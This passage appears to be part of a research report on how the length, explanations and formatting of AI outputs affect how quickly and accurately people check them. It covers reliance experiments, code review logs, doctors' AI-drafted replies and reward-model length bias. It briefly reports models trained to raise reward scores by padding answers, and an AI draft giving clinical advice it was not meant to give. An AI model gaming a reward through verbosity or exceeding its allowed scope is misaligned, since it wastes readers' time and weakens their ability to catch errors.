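The best evidence that longer explanations persuade readers comes from an experiment that varied the length of explanations for the same questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

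The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The short ones had 24 to 34, because the researchers prompted the model to use as few words as possible. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The researchers rotated the versions so that each question appeared about equally often at each length. Differences between questions therefore can't explain the results.

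Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data were 25 times as likely if explanation length affected confidence as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations compared with none, the Bayes factor was over 100.

The additional confidence did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the chance that a participant was more confident in the correct one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one. Both percentages are low partly because the researchers assigned phrases such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of whether the answer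 was right.

These participants had little chance to check the answers, because most lacked expertise in the subjects and the instructions for the trivia questions told them not to look anything up. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The experiment shows how length affects people who have little else by which to judge an answer. A manager with the refund policy open might pay less attention to length.

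A few accurate words about uncertainty were more useful than a longer explanation. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the judgments where the phrase about certainty matched the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. In these cases, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw the models' ordinary explanations. They did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

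The models in this study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are old, and they answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. But an earlier finding from medicine is consistent with the study's results. Bussone and colleagues (2015), as cited by Lage and colleagues, found that overly detailed explanations from clinical decision systems increased trust and led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

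*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of AI responses. The experiment independently varied whether the responses included an explanation and whether they included clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both additions make a response longer, but only the sources gave readers outside material to check it against.

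Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. A longer explanation can therefore help readers when it exposes a contradiction.

### Length and the errors people catch

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an AI output affects how well people catch its errors. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 outputs that GPT-5 had written for questions from a critical-thinking test. A typical question asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each output had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion to the wrong answer but left the reasoning intact.

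The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into a short, a medium and a long third. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an output correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct outputs | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

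The false acceptance rate was about 75% for short outputs, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. People accepted wrong short outputs about as often as correct ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart on these items.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length outputs may be a "sweet spot", with enough reasoning to examine but not so much that it overwhelms the reader. The data are too limited to establish this. If the three estimates for wrong outputs are independent, medium differs from short by about 2.3 standard errors and from long by about 1.8. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the statistical model, as the researchers describe it, allowed for differences between questions but not between participants.

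A bigger problem is that each question had only one output, at one length. The seven wrong outputs were split among three groups, so each group had only two or three on average. If the medium group happened to contain the easiest errors to spot, the results would look the same even if length had no effect. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each question at every length.

Even the "long" outputs in this study were short by chatbot standards. Half the outputs had 70 words or fewer, and the longest was shorter than the 200-word refund draft. Reading one at average speed would take between 11 and 38 seconds. The researchers did not record reading times, so we don't know whether people spent longer on the long outputs or skimmed them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose writing versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words with the same information.

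The planted errors were also all of one kind, a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning. A careful reader could catch them without any outside knowledge, and one participant remarked that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A wrong figure halfway through a report creates no such contradiction, and the best length for finding it may be quite different.

Additional text can help people who would otherwise have nothing to check a claim against. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, with no time limit. They were right 59% of the time when they saw only the claim, 73% with retrieved passages and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. They also decided significantly faster with explanations than with passages. But explanations didn't help when they were convincingly wrong, and the CSIRO study later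 found the same combination of faster decisions and more accepted errors.

### Reasoning, summaries and arguments on both sides

Many AI systems now show some form of reasoning with their answers, which can add a lot of text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how this affects people who can follow the subject but can't verify the answer. High-school graduates each judged eight AI answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct verdict.

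The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns are approximate, calculated with the signal-detection formulas used for the CSIRO study.

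| | Correct answers accepted | False acceptance rate | Accuracy | *Calculated:* d′ | *Calculated:* c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| One-sided argument | 74% | 58% | 58% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Two-sided argument | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

People who saw the full trace were just as accurate as those who saw the two-sided argument, and had a similar d′. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided argument improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but these figures don't support so sharp a distinction. The main difference is that people with the full trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while people with the two-sided argument kept about the same threshold for accepting an answer as those who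 saw only the answer.

The researchers also say that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% for the other versions. The evidence that two-sided arguments help is also weak. The false acceptance rate was 7 points lower with them than with the answer alone, but with about 100 judgments on wrong answers in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

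Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 57%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, whereas when they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some of this difference may arise because most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong.

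The explanations differed in more than length, so this study can't isolate the effect of length, but it does suggest that different readers need different amounts of text. People who said they already knew the answer to a problem were most accurate with the AI's answer alone (80%, compared with 62% to 79% for the other versions). Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with the two-sided argument (64%, compared with 47% for the answer alone). These subgroups are small, but cognitive load theory also predicts that an explanation useful to a beginner can burden an expert.

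One way to serve both readers is to hide the explanation until somebody asks for it. Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025), in *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, tested this with 96 people who analysed data with an AI assistant. Some participants saw explanations automatically and others only on request. Those who had to ask reported lower extraneous load, which was associated with more trust and better performance. The researchers varied how people received explanations but did not directly vary load, so the evidence that lower load improves performance is weaker than the evidence that providing explanations on request reduces load.

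If explanations were shown only on request, most branch managers could skip the history of the refund policy. But readers have to suspect a problem before they ask, so anything they need in order to notice an error, such as an exception or a warning about missing information, should be visible from the start.

### Layout, highlighting and interactive explanations

The effects of formatting are hard to separate from those of content because a new layout usually changes both. A table, for instance, may omit the words that explain how its rows relate. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) by generating four layouts from the same tagged set of reasoning steps.

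In the study, 125 undergraduates at two US universities each checked ten explanations of school mathematics problems. They decided whether each explanation was correct and, if not, which step contained the error. Each student saw only one of four layouts and had no time limit. The plain layout was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive. One showed text one step at a time with coloured highlights, another used lines of simplified program code, and the third used a diagram that linked each quantity to the next.

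| | Plain text | Step-by-step text | Program code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per explanation | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

All three interactive layouts led to significantly better verdicts than plain text, but did not differ significantly from one another. Pairwise differences in time were not significant. Average times differed by less than seven seconds, with standard deviations of 36 to 41 seconds.

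The verdicts are a weak measure because nine of the ten explanations each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, more than the average with any layout. Because only one explanation was correct, the study also provides little evidence about false rejections. The wrong step is much harder to guess, and on that measure the diagram's lead over plain text was even larger, at 19 points. The paper reports an identical test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the overall tests need checking against the original data.

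Unlike the plain text, the interactive layouts also included a short summary of the problem's numbers beside the explanation. This may have helped as much as the diagram did, because a reader who suspects a wrong number can immediately compare it with the summary. The table in the longer refund draft, by contrast, repeats the draft's own claims, and a manager would need the wording of the policy to check them.

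*HoT* (2025) comes closer to testing formatting alone. It showed people 120 AI answers, half of them wrong, with and without highlights on facts taken from the question. People verified the highlighted answers faster but were more inclined to believe them. According to Ramírez and colleagues (2019), whom *HoT* cites, good highlights reduce the time and effort of classifying text, while poor ones make people less accurate.

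When most answers are right, making readers more willing to believe them can still raise overall accuracy. *HoT* estimates that highlights would raise overall accuracy on real datasets, although people would also accept more of the wrong answers.

Interactive formatting can also show evidence alongside the claim. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool for checking web agents, which are AI systems that visit websites to complete a task. The tool shows interactive evidence from the pages behind the agent's answer, and it reduced the time people took to verify answers. Among trials with a correct final answer, people finished checking without leaving the tool in 23 of 46, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display. The extra material probably saved time because it replaced a search. However, as in the CSIRO study, the times exclude trials where people got the answer wrong.

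There is less direct evidence for ordinary headings, lists and tables. Reading research from before chatbots generally finds that headings help people find information and remember how a text is organised. That could help a manager find the exceptions in a refund draft, but the manager would still have to check whether they are right. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other ways of showing how a system scores credit applications. In Lage and colleagues' own pilot tests, rules also seemed easier to follow as separate lines than as paragraphs.

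Other studies record only preferences. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts headings, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji in answers from Compar:IA, a French website where people compare two models' answers and vote. These votes can show whether people like heavily formatted answers, but not whether such answers help them find the relevant part sooner or notice an error. None of the experiments above varied only the headings, bullet points or bold type in chatbot answers, so they don't establish whether such formatting saves checking time.

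Wording may matter more than layout, and randomized experiments can test both. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or AI simplifications, on subjects such as law, finance and biomedicine. Participants then answered comprehension questions, sometimes with the text still available. The researchers conclude that language models can make complex information easier to understand. A similar experiment could present the same AI answer as paragraphs, bullet points or a table, and measure reading time, comprehension and missed errors.

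### When extra words are worth reading

Extra words are worth reading if they save the reader more time than they take. The saving can come from less searching or from fewer missed errors. Let n be the number of extra words, s the minutes of other work they save, w the share of outputs that are wrong, ΔF the reduction in the false acceptance rate, and C the minutes lost to each missed error. At 238 words per minute, and leaving aside false rejections, the words save time overall if

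s + w × ΔF × C > n / 238.

Suppose an AI system adds a 60-word quotation from the refund policy, with the page number, and it takes about 15 seconds to read. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the quotation lowers the false acceptance rate from 60% to 40%, it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × C = 0.01C minutes per draft, where C is the number of minutes lost to each missed error. The quotation is then worth reading if C is more than 25. If it also saves the manager 15 seconds of searching through the policy, it is worth reading however small C is.

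The 400 extra words in the longer draft take about 100 seconds to read. They save no searching and don't help the manager find an error, so no value of C makes them worthwhile. If they also make the draft more convincing, ΔF is negative and the manager loses time both reading them and dealing with additional mistakes. The policy's history could still be worth including for a manager who has to explain the rule to an angry customer, a benefit the formula leaves out.

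The experiments suggest which additions are likely to reduce missed errors. Links to sources have the best support, because Kim and colleagues varied them independently and found that people relied less on wrong answers when links were included. An accurate statement of uncertainty also helps and takes only a few words. An argument that only supports the answer is riskier, as the CSIRO study showed, but it can still save time where errors are rare and easy to fix.

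The more readers a text has, the more effort is worth putting into cutting it. An editor at head office who spends ten minutes removing the 400 words would save 500 managers about 14 hours in total, but for a single reader the edit would take longer than reading the words. The number of readers doesn't affect whether the words are worth reading, because it multiplies the effort of reading and the benefits equally.

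## Measuring review time at work

A branch manager checking refund drafts at work may be more careful than people in experiments, because wrong refunds come out of the manager's budget, or less careful, because customers are waiting. In an experiment, the manager would check the drafts in a quiet room for a small bonus. The manager also knows the refund policy far better than most paid research participants would, and at work the draft may come from head office, where somebody else asked an AI system to write it.

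Researchers can measure review time at work by recording people's screens, analysing the logs that software already keeps, or surveying people. Recordings show in detail what someone was doing, but somebody has to watch and label them. Logs cover thousands of people cheaply, but they mostly record clicks. Surveys can cover any kind of work in any company, but they depend on what people remember.

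### The precedent of machine translation

Translators were correcting machine output long before chatbots existed. In post-editing, a machine translates a text and a human translator corrects the result. Hans Krings, in *Repairing Texts* (2001), divided the effort this takes into three kinds:

- **Temporal effort:** the time the translator spends
- **Technical effort:** the keystrokes needed to delete, insert and move words
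- **Cognitive effort:** the thinking needed to find an error and decide how to correct it

Technical effort is the easiest to count. A common measure divides the number of edits by the number of words in the corrected text, but this edit rate can be a poor guide to review time. Suppose a 200-word translation of the refund policy omits the word "not" from one rule. The edit rate is about 0.5%, yet the translator may have to compare every sentence with the original to find the error. Another 200-word translation misspells the chain's name 20 times. Its edit rate is 10%, but a search-and-replace command fixes it in seconds.

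Time reflects both typing and thinking, so it comes closest to what an employer pays for. To study the thinking separately, translation researchers have asked people to think aloud, measured the pauses between keystrokes and tracked eye movements. These methods are all harder to arrange in an office than counting edits, which studies of newer AI tools often do too.

### Recording programmers' screens

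*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used screen recordings to study how programmers spend their time with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Twenty-one people at Microsoft completed short coding tasks, averaging about 12 minutes. Immediately afterwards, they watched their recordings and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one.

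Participants spent an average of 22.4% of the session verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it didn't measure whether the tool saved time overall. The researchers also set the tasks, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before.

Mozannar and colleagues found that Copilot's log can understate checking time. The log recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, but programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion first and checked it later, for example because they wanted to see several lines together. For these suggestions, checking took an average of 3.3 seconds before acceptance and 15.2 seconds in total, so the log alone would have missed almost four-fifths of the checking time.

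Programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that people have put off checking.

### A randomised trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied people doing their own work instead of set tasks. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI for each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

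The trial estimated the proportional change in time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1.

The trial's estimate was S = 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted beforehand that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers reported their own task times. Reporting how long a task took is easier than judging how long it would have taken another way. The developers also expected AI to help, so any bias in their reports would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

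To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in detail. They analysed 84 of those hours after excluding some recordings, including broken ones and those whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. On 44 tasks where they could use AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which would be about 11 minutes in the 119-minute example.

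Those 11 minutes are more than half of the extra 19, but reviewing did not necessarily cause most of the slowdown. Developers also spent time prompting the AI and waiting for it, and they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. The 9% may also leave out some checking, because running code to see whether it works counted as testing, and a developer who was reading or thinking without touching anything may have looked idle.

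The two studies measured checking differently and on different tasks, so their figures of 22% and 9% of programming time don't show that checking fell. Mozannar and colleagues, who reported 22%, asked programmers to label their own thoughts on short tasks set by the researchers. Becker and colleagues, who reported 9%, had other people label what was visible on the screen while developers did longer tasks from their own projects.

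In the METR trial, three-quarters of developers said they read every line of AI-written code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, so they spent some of their review time on code they never used. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again without it.

These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects well, and the projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code on average. The researchers expected better results with unfamiliar code, small new projects or more reliable models.

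### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Negative numbers in the table mean tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
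| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

One reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The tasks where AI saves the most time were therefore the most likely to be missing, which probably makes the estimated savings too small. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the inconvenience.

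The other problem is that time per task became hard to measure, because developers increasingly did something unrelated while AI agents worked on a task by themselves. If a developer spends an hour alternating between two agents, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or half an hour. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the trial method as "now unreliable" for these reasons. Checking time is especially hard to assign, because a developer may read part of one agent's output while waiting for another. Detailed recordings could separate checking from waiting, but the second trial's published results give only total times.

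### AI drafts in doctors' inboxes

With software logs, researchers don't have to recruit people who will accept a camera on their screen or a ban on AI. Some of the best examples come from American hospitals, where patients message doctors through an online system and an AI model drafts replies without the doctor asking.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,679 replies by 122 primary-care doctors at UC San Diego Health. Of the 52 doctors who volunteered, the researchers randomly chose 25 to get AI drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. The other 70 doctors, from the same departments, did not get drafts.

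| | Median before drafts, immediate group | Estimated change with drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read time | 26 s | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Reply time | 70 s | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | 214 characters | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Doctors spent about six more seconds reading and perhaps four fewer replying, though the difference in reply time could be due to chance. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting the 20% saving the hospital had hoped for.

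The names of these measures are slightly misleading. Read time ran from the doctor's most recent selection of the message until they clicked a button to start a reply, so it covered both the patient's message and the AI draft. It left out the first reading if a doctor opened a message, went to see a patient and then selected the message again, but it included any phone call the doctor took with the message open. Reply time ran from that click until the doctor sent the message, so it included any checking done while editing the draft.

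The drafts needed checking. One told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, although the AI wasn't supposed to give clinical advice. The doctor kept only the opening pleasantry and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much. None of the three outcomes in the table measures errors, so a doctor who sent such a draft unchanged would just have had a short reply time.

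Later work suggests that the San Diego result also occurs elsewhere. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, found that clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. They wrote faster when they used a substantial part of it, but they spent longer reading, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. Clinicians choose which drafts to use, and the usable ones may be replies to simpler messages, so the faster writing can't all be credited to the AI.

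When clinicians used more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its text appeared in the message they sent. In Krings's terms, this suggests low technical effort, but it does not show how much thought they needed to decide the text was safe to send.

The share of drafts that clinicians use has a large effect on whether drafts save time. Suppose every draft takes r seconds to read, clinicians use a share u of them, and each one they use saves g seconds of writing. The drafts save time overall only if

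u × g > r.

If a draft takes 6 seconds to read (r), as in the San Diego estimate, and clinicians use 58% of drafts (u), each draft they use has to save more than about ten seconds, because the savings must also cover the time spent reading unused drafts. If they use only 20%, each has to save more than 30 seconds, which is over 40% of the San Diego doctors' median reply time before they had drafts.

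In a five-week pilot at Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave 162 clinicians AI-drafted replies to patient messages (*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*). Average use was 20%, according to the review *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, and clinicians reported significantly lower task load and work exhaustion. Another review, *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers*, reports that the clinicians did not save a significant amount of time.

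*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the trials with real inboxes, time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long. People may also rate a new tool generously or feel relieved because they check less, so self-reported effort can't show whether the drafts make the work easier.

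### Code review when output triples

Programmers often have to read AI output they did not request. A developer normally submits a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company where AI made developers much more productive.

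In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers in the same month, is that it raised output by a factor of 1.46.

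After the change, the company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers, based on 100 pull requests before the change and 310 after.

| | Before | After |
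|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered part of the gap, as their share of pull requests rose from about 19% to 84%. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code to read rose faster than the table suggests.

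These logs do not record how long anyone spent reading. A reviewer who studied a change for 20 minutes and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approved it after five seconds. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. But this is elapsed time, so if a reviewer reads for ten minutes on Monday and approves the change on Tuesday, it counts as a day. The changes labelled as AI-authored may also be harder in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

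It is also unclear whether lighter review let more errors through. Developers did not undo a larger share of pull requests, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored one with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, these measures include an error only once somebody notices it, and they would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

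The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its gain in output as an upper bound. In projects started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant. This smaller gain is easier to reconcile with METR's first trial on old, complex code. Other companies may have less AI output to review, but also less money for automated reviewers.

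### Surveys of "workslop"

Most offices keep no equivalent of a pull-request log for memos and slides, so estimates of the time people spend on them come mainly from surveys. The best-known figures concern "workslop", AI-made work that looks polished but lacks substance. According to News Ghana, 40% of employees surveyed had received some, and each case took an average of two hours to identify and fix. The figures come from a study by Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. BetterUp Labs is the research arm of a company that sells workplace coaching.

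The 40% figure depends on what respondents took to be workslop. They had to judge that a colleague's work came from an AI and that it was poor. They could have been wrong about either, so the true share could be higher or lower. For example, employees who failed to notice a bad AI-written report would not have counted it. Researchers have also not agreed on a general definition of AI "slop", which makes it hard to compare surveys.

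The two-hour average is even less certain, because people had to estimate their times from memory, and the worst cases are the easiest to remember. A few extreme cases can also raise an average considerably. If nine cases take 20 minutes each and one takes 17 hours, the average is two hours. An employer can't calculate the total time spent on workslop by multiplying two hours by 40% of the staff, because some people may receive it once and others every day.

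Sponsorship is a further reason for caution, because a company that sells coaching stands to gain when employers believe that their staff use AI badly. That doesn't make the figures false, and a university laboratory took part in the study, but sponsors can influence which questions go into a survey and which results make the headline. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employees think they have received such work, but weak evidence of how many hours they spend dealing with it.

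Companies that sell AI tools have the opposite interest, and their surveys usually ask the people who produce the output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes an internal Anthropic study in which staff reported large gains in their own productivity, and a 2025 survey by Google's DORA research programme in which most developers felt AI had made them more productive. Logs from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, showed review times rising steeply for the same developers. Faros benefits if employers worry about review times, so its figures need independent confirmation too. Both findings could still be correct, because one is about writing code and the other is about reviewing it.

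### Costs that move from sender to receiver

Suppose a regional manager uses AI to write a weekly update and saves 40 minutes. The update is longer than it used to be, and each recipient needs six more minutes to read it. If S is the sender's saving, N the number of recipients and r the extra time for each, the time saved overall is

S − N × r.

The company loses 20 minutes a week if there are ten recipients, but gains time if there are six or fewer. Timing only the regional manager would show a saving of 40 minutes in both cases.

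METR's first trial included the time developers spent responding to reviewers' comments in its outcome, but not the time reviewers spent reading. When developers could use AI, they produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so their reviewers may have had considerably more to read. The trial can't show how much longer that took them.

The extra reading time for recipients can also be trivial. The replies that patients received in San Diego were about 18% longer, or roughly seven words for a typical message. At average reading speed, a patient reads seven words in less than two seconds.

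The burden on readers is larger when the number of outputs grows and they have to judge each one. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference's subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but AI has made such writing easy to produce. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing when they judge a paper. He does not measure reviewing time, but in the situation he describes, a count of papers per author would rise even if reviewers could no longer keep up.

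Few studies are designed to measure both sides. Mohamed and colleagues found that the 39 studies of programmers in their review seldom followed whole teams or lasted long, and that communication between colleagues was one of the least studied aspects of productivity.

Measuring the effects of AI on both the people who write code and those who review it requires a suitable comparison group. If a company randomly gives AI to half the developers in each team, the other half will have to review some of the additional code. This may slow down their own work, which would make the AI users look more productive by comparison. The study by He and colleagues has a related problem. Its main estimate compares developers within the same month, so it leaves out any slowdown that affected everyone equally, such as one caused by a heavier reviewing load.

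A company could reduce this problem by choosing at random which whole teams get AI, because most authors would then be in the same group as their reviewers. But it would have far fewer units to compare. With 800 developers in teams of eight, it would be comparing 100 teams instead of 800 individuals. The experiment would also have to run long enough to include the reviewing, not just the writing.

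## Putting reading time and effort into a training reward

Preference rewards can make outputs slower to read, because many give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. Developers can already correct for length, and they could also subtract the reader's time or effort from the reward. But a reward that counts only effort can favour outputs that people accept without checking.

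### Length and formatting in preference rewards

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that a reward for length alone reproduces most of the gain from RLHF. According to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the reward model learns a bias towards length from the preference data. Training a language model to raise the reward model's score then largely trains it to write more.

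People's bias toward longer answers can be slight. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected answers 940, a difference of less than 2%. But if a reward model's score rises even a little with each extra sentence, adding sentences may be the easiest way to raise it. Training can therefore turn a slight bias into much longer answers.

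Formatting has a similar effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models often favour length, structured formats such as lists, agreement with the user, and broad statements that cover many points superficially. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text to these features. The longer refund draft, with its table and summary, might score higher for several of these reasons.

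AI judges, which developers often use instead of human raters, can have the same bias. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained with a simple rule based on the size of the models that wrote the examples. An average reader would need about eight seconds to read the extra text.

Some newer reward models err in the other direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one correct. The wrong answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both versions.

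An older model did no better than chance with the concise answers but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers, although their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. These models could score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one, though nearly any reader would be better off with the correct one.

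People sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of human votes in which the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The researchers selected these cases to test reward models, so the set doesn't show how common such votes are.

### Correcting for length

Length-controlled comparisons correct the evaluation of a finished model, not its training. They estimate how often one model's answers would beat another's if both were equally long. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that in AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare chatbots, this correction raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction makes the AI judge better at predicting what people prefer, but those preferences may not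 account for reading time.

Verbosity benchmarks measure surplus text directly. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduce YapBench, a set of 304 requests for which a very short answer is enough. They include unclear messages such as "help", factual questions and one-line programming tasks. If L is the length of the model's answer in characters and B the length of the shortest sufficient answer, the score is

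YapScore = max(0, L − B).

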